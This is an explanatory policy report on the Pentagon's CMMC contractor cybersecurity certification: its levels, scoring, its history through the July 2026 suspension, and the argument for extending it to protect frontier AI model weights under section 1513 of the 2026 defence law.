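# The Pentagon's contractor cybersecurity certification (CMMC) as a template for securing AI model weights

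## What CMMC certifies and what it means to secure model weights

The US Department of Defense uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that its contractors protect sensitive government information on their own computer systems. The department, commonly called the Pentagon, has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. About 200,000 private companies sell it goods and services, from weapon systems to maintenance, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. If a contract requires a CMMC status, a company without that status cannot win it.

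Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now sell to the Pentagon too. A thief would most want their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The defence authorization law for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to build a security framework for AI, weights included, as an extension of existing frameworks such as CMMC, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026).

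### The information CMMC protects

CMMC covers two kinds of unclassified information. Federal contract information is anything not intended for public release that the government provides, or a company generates for it, under a contract for a product or service. It excludes payment details and anything already on a public website. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or holds, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect. Typical examples are technical data with a military use and information about naval nuclear propulsion.

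GAO notes that information a company keeps in its own systems is not CUI if it neither came from an agency nor was produced for one. The weights of a commercial model that a lab trained for its own purposes would therefore ordinarily not be CUI, and CMMC as it stands would protect them only if they happened to share a system with government information.

The duty to protect this information is older than CMMC. Since 2016, a clause in the general federal purchasing rules has obliged companies to meet 15 basic requirements for federal contract information. For CUI, the obligation comes from clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the rulebook that supplies the clauses in defence contracts. The clause binds contractors to the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CMMC mostly added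 verification. A second DFARS clause, 252.204-7021, took effect on 10 November 2025 and makes a CMMC status a condition of the contract.

### Three levels and who assesses them

The binding rules are in Part 170 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, published in the eCFR as *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). They set three levels, and the official running a purchase picks one based on the information involved, how critical the programme is and how serious a loss would be.

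| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses | Unmet requirements at award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic requirements | The contractor, every year | None |
| 2 | CUI | 110, from NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2 | The contractor or a third-party assessor, every three years | Some, with a score of at least 88 out of 110 |
| 3 | CUI in the most critical programmes | The same 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years, after a third-party assessor has passed the 110 | Some of the 24, with at least 20 met; none of the 110 |

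Level 1 covers basic measures such as limiting access to authorised users, escorting visitors and running protection against malicious code. Most of the argument about CMMC concerns Level 2, because the same 110 requirements can be checked in two quite different ways. In a self-assessment the contractor grades itself, while in a certification assessment a private firm does the grading. That firm, known as a third-party assessor (C3PAO), must be authorised by the programme's single accreditation body, currently The Cyber AB. Under the original plan, a contractor handling CUI in the defence categories would need the outside assessor. In either case the grader works through objectives that NIST has published for each requirement and accepts only final evidence, so draft policies don't count.

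Level 3 is for CUI that needs protection against "advanced persistent threats", meaning well-resourced attackers who pursue one target over a long period and adapt to its defences. The Pentagon took 24 of the 35 enhanced requirements in SP 800-172, including a security operations centre that runs around the clock, an incident team that can deploy within 24 hours, penetration testing at least once a year, and the physical or logical isolation of systems. The assessors come from the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC). The Pentagon expects only about 1% of its contractors to need this level, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 3*.

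The Pentagon suspended the outside-assessment phase on 13 July 2026, so only the self-assessment requirements now apply. Until it reinstates that phase, no contractor needs a third-party assessment for Level 2 or a DIBCAC assessment for Level 3, according to Morrison Foerster's *Department of War Suspends CMMC* (2026). The Department of War says on its programme page that it will rely on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments" in the meantime. Part 170 was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-August.

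### The score, the plan of action and the yearly affirmation

A Level 2 assessment starts at 110 points. Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, a contractor loses five points for each unmet requirement whose absence could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI, three where the effect is specific and confined, and one where it is limited or indirect. Partial credit is available only for multifactor authentication and encryption. A contractor loses three points instead of five if it requires multifactor authentication for remote and privileged users but not for everyone else, or if its encryption works but lacks federal validation. Scores can fall well below zero because 42 of the 110 requirements carry a fixed weight of five. A company with a written security plan and nothing else in place would score minus 203. Without the plan, the assessor cannot complete the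 assessment or give a score.

Final status requires all 110 points. A contractor that scores at least 88 points, 80% of the maximum, can get conditional status if it lists what is missing in a plan of action with dates. Apart from the encryption case, only one-point requirements may go in the plan, and six requirements may never go in it, including escorting visitors and keeping logs of physical access. A contractor that misses one five-point requirement therefore scores 105 and gets no status, while one that misses twenty of the deferrable one-point requirements scores 90 and can take the contract.

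The contractor then has 180 days to close every item. The same kind of assessor that did the original assessment checks only those items: the contractor itself after a self-assessment, a third-party assessor after a certification, or DIBCAC at Level 3. If the contractor misses the deadline, its status expires and it is ineligible for further awards at that level until it earns a new status. The Pentagon can also apply standard contractual remedies to current work.

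A requirement can also count as met without full compliance. An assessor must mark it as met if the contractor has a temporary deficiency and is visibly correcting it under an operational plan, for which the rule sets no deadline. The same applies to equipment that cannot fully comply, such as test rigs or medical devices, if the security plan describes the exception.

Between assessments, the programme relies on a senior official of the company, who must affirm in a Pentagon database, after each assessment and every year from then on, that the company has implemented the requirements and will maintain them. Under the corresponding part of the DFARS, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification*, an affirmation stays current for at most one year and a final Level 3 assessment for at most three, in both cases only if the company's compliance has not changed.

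The Pentagon enforces CMMC through its contracts. According to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), a contracting officer will not award a contract, exercise an option or extend the period of performance if the company has no current passing result at the required level. Senior acquisition officials can waive the requirement in very limited circumstances. The Pentagon can also send DIBCAC to re-examine any contractor, and DIBCAC's finding overrides the status on record.

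A CMMC status applies to an information system, and a company may have many. Before an assessment, the contractor specifies which of its systems handle the protected information or guard those that do, and the assessor examines those systems. Many contractors keep CUI in an enclave, a separate part of the network, and leave the rest of the business out of scope.

### Model weights, and why theft is hard to live with

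A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. The standard account of how to guard that file is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the nonprofit research organisation RAND. It treats the weights as combining everything expensive about a model: the data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing power. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

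Someone who steals the file skips all of that. To run the model, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure it had before training. RAND put the cost of computing in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words of text, and a competent thief might infer the architecture from the weights. A copy is therefore worth nearly as much as the original, and for some purposes more. A developer that serves its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this for a copy on somebody else's machines.

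A stolen copy of the weights does become outdated, since it brings only part of the know-how that goes into the next model. Protecting that know-how is a different security problem. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) describes it as spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, where a short conversation can give some of it away. Weights, by contrast, are a definite file, terabytes in size for a frontier model, so a bulk transfer is at least possible to notice, and most people who use a model never need to read the file directly. But the developer can't simply lock the weights away, because they have to stay loaded on machines that answer customers all day.

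Theft of weights is also permanent. A company can change a stolen password or patch a hole in its software, but nobody can recall a stolen file or switch off a copy that someone else is running. A stolen engineering drawing can't be recalled either, but the thief still needs a factory to use it. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time as having leaked irreversibly by 2024, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The owner may not find out about a theft because, as SecurityWeek points out, a skilled intruder can copy weights without altering the original file.

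RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways attackers could steal model weights. Most will be familiar to any security team, such as exploiting unpatched software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others involve bribery, planting a job candidate, tampering with a supplier's equipment or an armed break-in. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38. It judged eight to be beyond criminals and lone insiders but probably within reach of states.

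The experts largely agreed on what weaker attackers can do and that insiders are a serious risk. They disagreed much more about the strongest attackers, whose operations mostly stay secret, so there is the least evidence about the attackers national security officials worry about most. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who was also the lead author of RAND's study, expects weaker groups to become more capable as AI models start to help them.

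RAND grouped attackers into five classes and defined a security level (SL) to match each:

- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort.
- SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations.
- SL5 could plausibly stop those same organisations when the target is their top priority.

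The Pentagon mainly sorts contractors by the sensitivity of the information they hold and then prescribes requirements, while RAND starts with the attacker and works out what defences are needed. Only CMMC Level 3 is designed with a particular class of attacker in mind. Labs do not publish where they stand on RAND's scale. In a talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and said this was her own estimate.

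Under a CMMC-style rule based on RAND's scale, the Pentagon would write a security level into the solicitation for an AI contract, and bidders would have to demonstrate that level for the systems that hold their weights. The rule would bind only developers that choose to sell to the government, and some may choose not to if the demands are too strict. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) identifies this limit in a similar scheme for federal purchasing generally. Could the Pentagon refuse AI contracts to companies that cannot show a set level of weight security?

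## How CMMC was written, rewritten and suspended, 2019 to 2026

### When contractors vouched for themselves

Before CMMC, the Pentagon accepted contractors' word that they met its cybersecurity requirements. The DFARS clause behind today's obligations, 252.204-7012, dates from 2013. In 2015 the Pentagon rewrote it around NIST SP 800-171 and gave contractors until 31 December 2017 to implement that standard. A company that signed a contract containing the clause agreed to meet the standard and to report any cyber incident within 72 hours, but it did not have to send the Pentagon a score, a certificate or any other evidence of its defences.

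Pentagon guidance in 2017 let a company count the standard as implemented by that year's deadline if it had a written security plan and a plan of action listing the requirements it had not yet met. The guidance set no date for meeting them, so a contractor could sign in good faith with dozens undone, and the Pentagon had no routine way of finding out how many.

Thefts made this hard to defend. The Washington Post reported in June 2018 that hackers working for the Chinese government had taken 614 gigabytes of data that January and February from a contractor for a Navy undersea warfare centre. The material included plans for a supersonic missile that submarines could fire at ships. It was stored on the company's own unclassified network, the kind the DFARS clause was meant to protect. In July 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the contractors it had examined did not consistently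 meet the requirements.

A task force reviewing the Pentagon's dealings with suppliers suggested spot checks on the smaller ones, according to PubKGroup's *Pentagon Planning New Steps to Shore up Smaller Suppliers' Cybersecurity*. The Pentagon chose instead to have every contractor inspected before it could win work.

### Version 1.0

The Pentagon announced CMMC in 2019. The first version went a good deal further than checking requirements that contractors already had.

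In December 2019, Congress gave the effort a deadline of 1 February 2020. Section 1648 of the defence authorization law for fiscal year 2020 required the Pentagon to develop a "consistent, comprehensive framework" for the defence industry's cybersecurity by then (Federal Register, 2024). The law left most of the design to the Pentagon, which published version 1.0 on 31 January.

Version 1.0 had five levels. Level 1 had 17 practices, equivalent to today's 15 basic requirements, and Level 5 had 171. Level 3, for companies holding CUI, had 130 practices, made up of all 110 from SP 800-171 and 20 that the Pentagon took from elsewhere. The 20 included blocking lookups of malicious web addresses, opening suspicious email in an isolated environment, and making and testing backups.

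Besides the practices, CMMC required "maturity processes", which gave the programme the M in its name. From Level 2 upwards, assessors would check whether a company had made security a habit. Level 2 required a written policy for each area of security and documented procedures for carrying it out. Level 3 added a plan with money and people assigned to it, Level 4 a regular review of whether the measures worked, and Level 5 a standard approach across the whole organisation. The idea came from software engineering, where Carnegie Mellon University, which helped to write CMMC, had long graded organisations this way. The requirement made some sense, because a company can install a control for an inspection and neglect it afterwards, but it also meant that a company with working defences could fail for lack of paperwork.

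Two further choices made the first version strict. Every contractor would need a certificate from an outside assessor, including the many that held nothing more sensitive than federal contract information. Only suppliers of purely commercial off-the-shelf products were exempt. The Pentagon also closed the 2017 loophole completely by allowing no plans of action, so a company that missed one practice at its level would get no certificate.

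Katie Arrington, then chief information security officer in the Pentagon's acquisition office and the programme's public face, told contractors to expect version 1.0 requirements in requests for proposals that November, according to PubKGroup's *New CMMC Rules for Defense Contractors to Come in November*. The Pentagon needed a contract rule to add the requirements, and it used an interim one, which takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. The rule appeared on 29 September 2020 and took effect on 30 November.

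Under the interim rule, CMMC would start with a few pilot contracts and extend to nearly all contracts from 1 October 2025. The rule also required any company subject to SP 800-171 to score itself out of 110 and post the result in a Pentagon database before it could win a contract, though in most cases nobody checked the score. This self-scoring requirement attracted less attention than the phase-in but has lasted longer.

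### The 2021 review and version 2.0

By the end of March 2021 the Pentagon had postponed the first pilot solicitations from March to April or May, according to Holland & Knight's *CMMC Stakeholders* (2021). That same month the new administration began an internal review of the programme, drawing on more than 850 public comments on the interim rule. Many companies thought CMMC was too complicated, and the smaller ones feared the cost.

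The programme also lost Arrington. The Pentagon suspended her in May 2021 over an alleged disclosure of classified information, and she sued, according to PubKGroup's *Pentagon Reassigns CMMC, SCRM Programs to DoD CIO*. The department abolished her post and moved CMMC from the acquisition office, which handles purchasing, to the chief information officer, who runs the Pentagon's technology. Arrington later returned to the Pentagon and served as its chief information officer.

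The Pentagon released version 2.0 in November 2021 and published a formal notice on the 17th. The new version cut the five levels to three and dropped every maturity process. The level for CUI lost its 20 extra practices, leaving only the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. The top level had required 61 practices beyond those 110 in version 1.0, and the Pentagon eventually reduced that number to 24. Version 2.0 also allowed plans of action again, with limits, and created a waiver process.

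The largest change was that companies without CUI, which made up most of the industry, would now assess themselves every year instead of needing an outside assessor. Eric Crusius, a government contracts lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Pentagon Strips Down CMMC Program to Streamline Industry Cyber Assessments* (2021), warned that this made life "more dangerous for contractors". He was referring to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. A contractor that assesses itself lacks the partial protection that passing an outside assessment would give it if its security turned out to be deficient.

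GAO attributes the simplification to concerns about the first framework's complexity. The Pentagon also said it wanted to cut costs for small businesses and stay closer to accepted standards. These aims were reasonable, since federal contract information is rarely worth the price of an outside inspection, and the Pentagon would have had to explain and maintain its own list of extra practices by itself. But tested backups and email filtering are ordinary good security, and the Pentagon removed them from the requirements for companies holding sensitive military data mainly because they were not already on NIST's list.

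### Four years of rulemaking

When the Pentagon announced version 2.0, it stopped the pilots and said it would not put CMMC requirements into contracts until it had finished new rules. It needed a programme rule to set up the scheme and a contract rule to add it to the DFARS.

The Pentagon proposed the programme rule on 26 December 2023. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government and has itself undergone security assessments by several agencies, supported the programme in its comments. MITRE (2024) called in-person, independent audits "a fundamental necessity" for making contractors carry out the DFARS clause, and cited the intrusions since 2017.

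The final programme rule followed on 15 October 2024 and took effect that December, so assessors could start work before any contract required a certificate. The Pentagon made two concessions to industry in the rule. It extended the opening phase, which covers only self-assessment, from six months to a year, and it dropped a proposal to require outside IT service providers to hold their own certificates. Assessors instead examine those services as part of the contractor's assessment.

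The rule also tied CMMC to Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, so the programme entered contracts with a standard that NIST had already replaced. NIST had published Revision 3, which reorganised the standard, in May 2024. The Pentagon had told contractors to stay with Revision 2, which companies had spent years preparing for and assessors had trained on.

The contract rule went out for comment on 15 August 2024 and became final on 10 September 2025. It took effect on 10 November 2025, four years after version 2.0 was announced. The final text (Federal Register, 2025) requires subcontractors to file their own results and affirmations. For the first three years, the clause goes only into contracts that the Pentagon selects. After that, it applies to every contract in which the contractor will use its own systems to handle protected information, except purchases solely of commercial off-the-shelf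 items.

The Pentagon divided those three years into phases, each starting on 10 November:

- Phase 1 (2025) required self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, although a programme office could already ask for an outside assessment if it wanted one.
- Phase 2 (2026) would have made third-party assessment the normal condition for contracts involving CUI.
- Phase 3 (2027) would have brought in the Level 3 assessments.
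- Phase 4 (2028) would have extended the requirements to every contract they fit.

Congress passed section 1513, the provision on AI security, about five weeks into Phase 1. CMMC then had final rules and a date for outside inspection, eleven months away. GAO's audit in March 2026 found that the rollout plans addressed six of the seven elements GAO looks for in a strategy, but only partly addressed the seventh, the outside factors that could stop the programme from reaching its goals.

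### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the move to Phase 2, due that November, and all later milestones in a memorandum signed by Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer. Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, issued a second memorandum to the officials who write contracts. According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, he told them to remove third-party Level 2 requirements and Level 3 requirements from solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change. The suspension therefore also affected Phase 1, removing outside assessments that some programme offices had already asked for.

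Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm, called this a surprise reversal after rulemaking that stretched back to 2019. Davies told reporters that day that her office had not yet informed the Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors. Neither memorandum repealed the programme rule, and Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* describes the suspension as temporary. But when reporters asked whether the review might lead to cancelling the whole programme, Davies and Duffey did not rule it out.

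The official reason for the pause was cost and its effect on the supply of contractors. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) cites reports from the US Small Business Administration that CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Duffey said that the pause would keep companies in the market "at a time when we need them most". Davies added a practical reason, that there were far too few approved assessors to inspect everyone by November.

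The Pentagon partly caused that shortage. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports that misconceptions about the programme and its long delays led some vendors to put off preparing. They had some reason to wait, since a company that bought in help for version 1.0 in 2020 saw the Pentagon drop the extra practices a year later, while a company that did nothing lost very little. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Dave Schroeder of the University of Wisconsin-Madison thought the Pentagon probably suspended the requirements because too few contractors would be ready. If so, the delays helped to cause the lack of readiness that then justified another delay. Waiting has now been the right choice twice, so contractors will be less likely to believe any future deadline for outside assessment.

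The duty to protect the information did not change, and contractors must still post their scores. Byte Back's lawyers thought the posted scores now mattered more, since investigators could use them as evidence in False Claims Act cases. They also noted that the announcement came, awkwardly, on the same day that the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies from the United States and abroad warned that Russian hackers were targeting badly configured routers in several industries, including defence.

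### The task force and its request for information

Davies set up a CMMC Reform Task Force the same day and gave it 60 days to review the whole programme. Its members came from the SBA, the White House and several Pentagon offices, including those for acquisition, intelligence and security, law, and legislative affairs, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Davies would not name the members or say how many there were.

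The task force asked industry to comment by 14 August. Five of the request's seven questions concerned cost and administrative burden, by the count of Secureframe (2026), which sells compliance software. The task force asked which expenses were most burdensome, which of the NIST controls actually reduced risk, and whether the Pentagon could accept commercial security products that companies already used. The stated purpose, quoted by the SBA Office of Advocacy, was to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens" on smaller and non-traditional companies.

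The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages. Davies told a conference on 9 September that more than half of the respondents favoured the pause and some level of reform, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. The respondents were largely those who pay for compliance, and the Pentagon had asked them mostly about its cost, so a majority described only as "more than 50%" is not especially large. It also combines companies that want no certification with companies that want a better one.

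The criticisms themselves are more useful than the count. Several would matter to anyone designing a similar programme:

- Davies objected to "point-in-time" assessment. An inspection every three years shows what a company's defences were like that week, while attackers change their methods constantly. She wants something closer to continuous checking.
- CMMC is about data and has nothing on the resilience of a production line, although much of what the Pentagon buys comes from factories whose machines are themselves open to attack.
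- Government offices mark CUI inconsistently, so a contractor may not know which of its files the rules cover. Respondents asked the Pentagon to enforce its own marking rules and to issue standard guidance on common types of data.

The complaint about marking is more about the government's conduct than the certificate. Suspending outside assessments does not fix the problem, because a contractor that assesses itself has the same trouble working out which of its files count.

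Universities, which do much defence research, took a middle position. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). The assessors asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors were following federal policy, and Davies conceded that this was "still something that we need to resolve". The Cyber AB defended the private assessment market as the opposite of bureaucracy, but accepted that the programme had duplicate paperwork and that assessors did not always interpret requirements in the same way. Both the Cyber AB and the assessors have an obvious interest in the outcome, but the assessors' question about proof is fair.

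The 60 days ran out on 11 September, and observers then expected the final report in late September or early October. By 27 October the task force had outlined several short-term and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Such steps don't amend the regulation. If the Pentagon wants a binding third version of CMMC, it will probably have to go back through rulemaking, and the second version took almost three years to go from announcement to final programme rule.

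Meanwhile, the rest of the government has been moving towards the requirements that the Pentagon no longer has outsiders check. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that government-wide rules on how contractors handle CUI were close to completion in October 2026. The rules will require contractors to meet NIST security standards and report breaches within 72 hours.

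### Whether "dilution" is the right word

In August 2026 Arrington, by then a former official, returned to the argument in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026), holding that this was no time to loosen the standard. The changes made over seven years affected some parts of CMMC more than others, so whether the original programme was steadily diluted depends on which part one looks at.

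| Change | Kept | Removed | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0, November 2021 | The 110 requirements; a CMMC status as a condition of award | 20 extra practices for CUI; all maturity processes; two levels; outside assessment for companies without CUI; the ban on plans of action | Any use in contracts, until new rules were final |
| Programme and contract rules, October 2024 and September 2025 | The 110 requirements, in Revision 2; outside assessment for most companies with CUI | The proposed separate certificates for IT service providers | Use in all applicable contracts, from October 2025 to November 2028 |
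| Suspension, July 2026 | The 110 requirements; self-assessment, posted scores and yearly affirmations | Third-party Level 2 and all Level 3 requirements in solicitations and contracts | Phases 2, 3 and 4, with no new date |

The charge is mostly wrong about the requirements for CUI. The 110 requirements of SP 800-171 were the core of the first version, and contractors must still meet them today. The Pentagon did drop the 20 extra practices in 2021, but no contractor ever had to meet them to win work, because version 1.0 never got beyond planned pilots.

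Version 1.0 would have required outside assessment of practically the whole industry, which the Pentagon has put at between 220,000 and 300,000 companies. Version 2.0 lowered the number to roughly 80,000, according to an estimate cited by Poireault, although Davies put it at more than 100,000 in July 2026. The suspension reduced it to zero. The deadline for everyone to comply moved from October 2025 to November 2028 and was then dropped.

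One part of the programme is stricter than when it started. Before the interim rule of 2020, a contractor made no commitment more specific than the clause it had signed. Now it must post a score and affirm it every year, so a company that lies leaves much better evidence than it would have in 2017.

It is fair to say that CMMC's verification was diluted, but misleading to say the same of its requirements. Verification was the reason for having CMMC, though, and the rules still in force are a better-documented version of the arrangement it was supposed to replace.

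When Congress named CMMC as a model in December 2025, the programme still included plans for outside inspection. A framework that adopted the programme as it runs today would instead have a frontier lab assess its own protection of its weights and an official of the lab sign the result.

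## The case for extending CMMC to AI

Section 1513 orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to make contractors follow it, but apart from naming CMMC, it doesn't mention certificates or outside assessors. The case for certifying frontier labs is therefore strongest when it combines the arguments of two groups that seldom write about each other's subject. Advocates of section 1513 want AI vendors to meet security requirements but mostly don't say who should check. Defenders of CMMC emphasize the checking, but they have in mind companies that hold the government's data, not labs that hold their own weights.

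### How the provision reached the law

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved an early version of the provision in July 2025. According to Friedman's *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement* (2025), the same bill ordered a report on how CMMC affected small businesses, so the committee already knew of the complaints that the Pentagon would cite a year later when it suspended outside assessments. The full Senate passed the provision on 9 October as section 1627 of its bill, alongside a proposal for a public-private partnership to protect highly capable AI systems. The House bill, passed a month earlier, had a section on AI security across the Pentagon's own operations, according to GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025).

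The leaders of the armed services committees negotiated one text from both bills without a conference committee, according to Greenberg Traurig. The text became law on 18 December 2025.

In the final law, section 1512 orders a security policy for the AI that the Pentagon uses, and section 6601 has the National Security Agency write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1513 is the one that leads to binding terms for companies that sell AI to the Pentagon.

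### What section 1513 orders

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, starts with a rather narrow purpose. The framework is to set cybersecurity and physical security standards "to mitigate risks to the Department of Defense from the use of such technologies". That wording alone is better suited to a compromised model at the Pentagon than to a stolen model held by someone else, but the clauses that follow are broader.

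The framework must address "all relevant aspects" of security, of which the law lists seven. One is the "unintended exposure or theft of artificial intelligence systems or data". The others are insider threats, training, supply chains (including counterfeit parts and poisoned training data), tampering, security management through monitoring and incident reporting, and an evaluation of commercial monitoring products. The insider item concerns the Pentagon's own workforce, although the insiders best placed to copy a model's weights work at the lab. The list is not exhaustive, so the Pentagon could add the lab's staff.

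**Proportionality.** Security must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks of the technology "being stolen or tampered with". This is probably the section's most important clause for model weights. CMMC sets a contractor's level mainly by the category of government information it holds. Under this clause, security would depend on the harm a theft could cause, and so on what the model can do in the wrong hands rather than how the Pentagon uses it. If the department bought a model only to draft routine paperwork, but the same model could plan a serious cyberattack, its security would have to reflect the risk of the cyberattack.

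The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest attackers most, based on risk assessments and threat reporting. Its requirements must address the threat from those attackers, and the strictest must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". In federal law, national security systems are those that handle classified information or that the government uses for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons.

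CMMC has no level that high. All three of its levels cover only unclassified information, so the Pentagon could not satisfy the clause just by placing frontier labs in Level 3. It would need a new top tier designed against a particular class of attacker, as the levels on RAND's scale are. In effect, Congress ordered an attacker-based tier built on CMMC's contracting system.

Where feasible, the additional requirements should suit all Pentagon software, with some components specific to highly capable AI. A later clause requires the rules to be "narrowly tailored" to the AI technology and to what the company does with it, since developing a model is a different job from hosting one. These instructions are in tension, and the obvious way to satisfy both is to add AI modules to a common baseline, much as Level 3 now builds on Level 2.

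The framework must, "to the maximum extent feasible", draw on NIST's SP 800 series and take the form of "an extension or augmentation" of existing Pentagon frameworks, "including" CMMC. The law firm Freshfields, in *AI Supply Chain and Security*, took this as an endorsement of CMMC as the natural platform for AI security, and told companies that the programme was unlikely to be abandoned. But the wording lists CMMC as only one example of the Pentagon's frameworks, and the Pentagon judges what is feasible. The wording does still favour extension, because officials who want to build something separate need a reason why adding to what exists would not work.

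The Pentagon must amend the DFARS "or take other similar action" to make companies implement the framework. The requirement applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI under a contract or other agreement. The definition of covered AI expressly includes model weights, though how far it reaches inside a lab is debatable. "Similar action" lets the Pentagon use something quicker than a DFARS amendment, and probably weaker.

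The law requires the Pentagon to consider the costs and benefits of the requirements, both for itself and for the country's "technological leadership". In particular, officials must weigh the security benefits against any slowing of AI development and deployment. Where feasible, they must also openly compare competing requirements to find the mix that gives the most benefit for the least cost.

A lab could use this clause to resist almost any expensive control, but the clause does require a weighing, which has to include the harm from theft. The Pentagon held itself to a lower standard in July 2026. *Rulemaking by Memo* (McLaughlin and Rishikof, 2026) reports that the two suspension memoranda discuss barriers, burden and red tape but never mention espionage, China or Russia, and calls this a weighing "with one side of the scale left empty". A decision on AI security made in the same way would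 be hard to reconcile with section 1513.

Congress set no date for the framework or for the contract rule. The framework must contain its own timelines, milestones, funding and measures of progress, but these will come only with the framework itself. The only fixed date was for a status update to the congressional defence committees, due within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The same law set deadlines for other AI work. The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set up a committee on the future of AI, and it has until June 2027 to finish a framework for assessing AI models. Crowell & Moring cited CMMC's slow start as a warning. CMMC had a deadline, so a date in the statute would not have guaranteed speed, but it would have given Congress grounds to complain about delays.

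### Why supporters want to use CMMC's machinery

Regulating frontier labs directly would require Congress to pass a law granting new powers and probably creating a new agency. The Pentagon already has the power to set terms for what it buys. CMMC supplies the contract clause, a database for results, a yearly affirmation by a senior official, rules for subcontractors and, for the most demanding cases, government assessors. Extending it to AI would add new requirements to a system that officials and defence lawyers have already spent years learning.

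Extending CMMC to AI also suits the politics of 2026. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, rejects the idea that security requires a licensing regime for AI development, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. CMMC is a condition of sale rather than a licence, because a lab that dislikes it can keep training models and sell them to others. Section 866 of the 2026 defence law also told the Pentagon to standardise its cybersecurity requirements for contractors by June 2026, cut the number of one-off contract rules and centralise approval of new ones, according to Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*. A separate rulebook for AI vendors would undermine that standardisation.

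McLaughlin and Rishikof argue that both CMMC rules still have the force of law, even though the Pentagon has suspended outside assessments, arguably the most important part of the program. They accept that the Pentagon may delay a phase, but doubt that it can use a memorandum to order officials to remove assessment requirements from existing contracts, or to forbid waivers that the regulation allows, without the public notice and comment that produced the rules. A court would have to settle that. Either way, the legal structure for outside assessments still exists, and the Pentagon could resume them without starting again.

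Supporters say tiered requirements address concerns about burden. Under section 1513, a small firm hosting a narrow model that predicts engine faults would face modest requirements, and only developers of the most capable models would face the top tier. The cost complaints behind the July suspension came largely from small suppliers, while a top tier for weights would apply to a few very large companies.

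Arrington, who built CMMC, concedes that it is poorly targeted. Two subcontractors doing nearly identical work can get completely different assessments, she writes, because somebody has to judge by hand whether their data counts as CUI. Some small businesses face heavy requirements for data that is not really CUI, while others with sensitive data face lighter ones. She would have AI software make a first pass through contract language and leave the decision to an official. Weights are an easier case because nobody has to interpret a statement of work to tell which file is the model. Officials would still have to judge how dangerous the model would be if stolen, which is hard, but they would do so once per model instead of once per document.

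Arrington makes the most direct argument for requiring proof of security before awarding a contract. She says she created CMMC because self-attestation was failing, and that adversaries noticed long before Washington did. "Unverified promises are not a security strategy," she writes. McLaughlin and Rishikof similarly argue that the suspension makes insecurity "harder to see".

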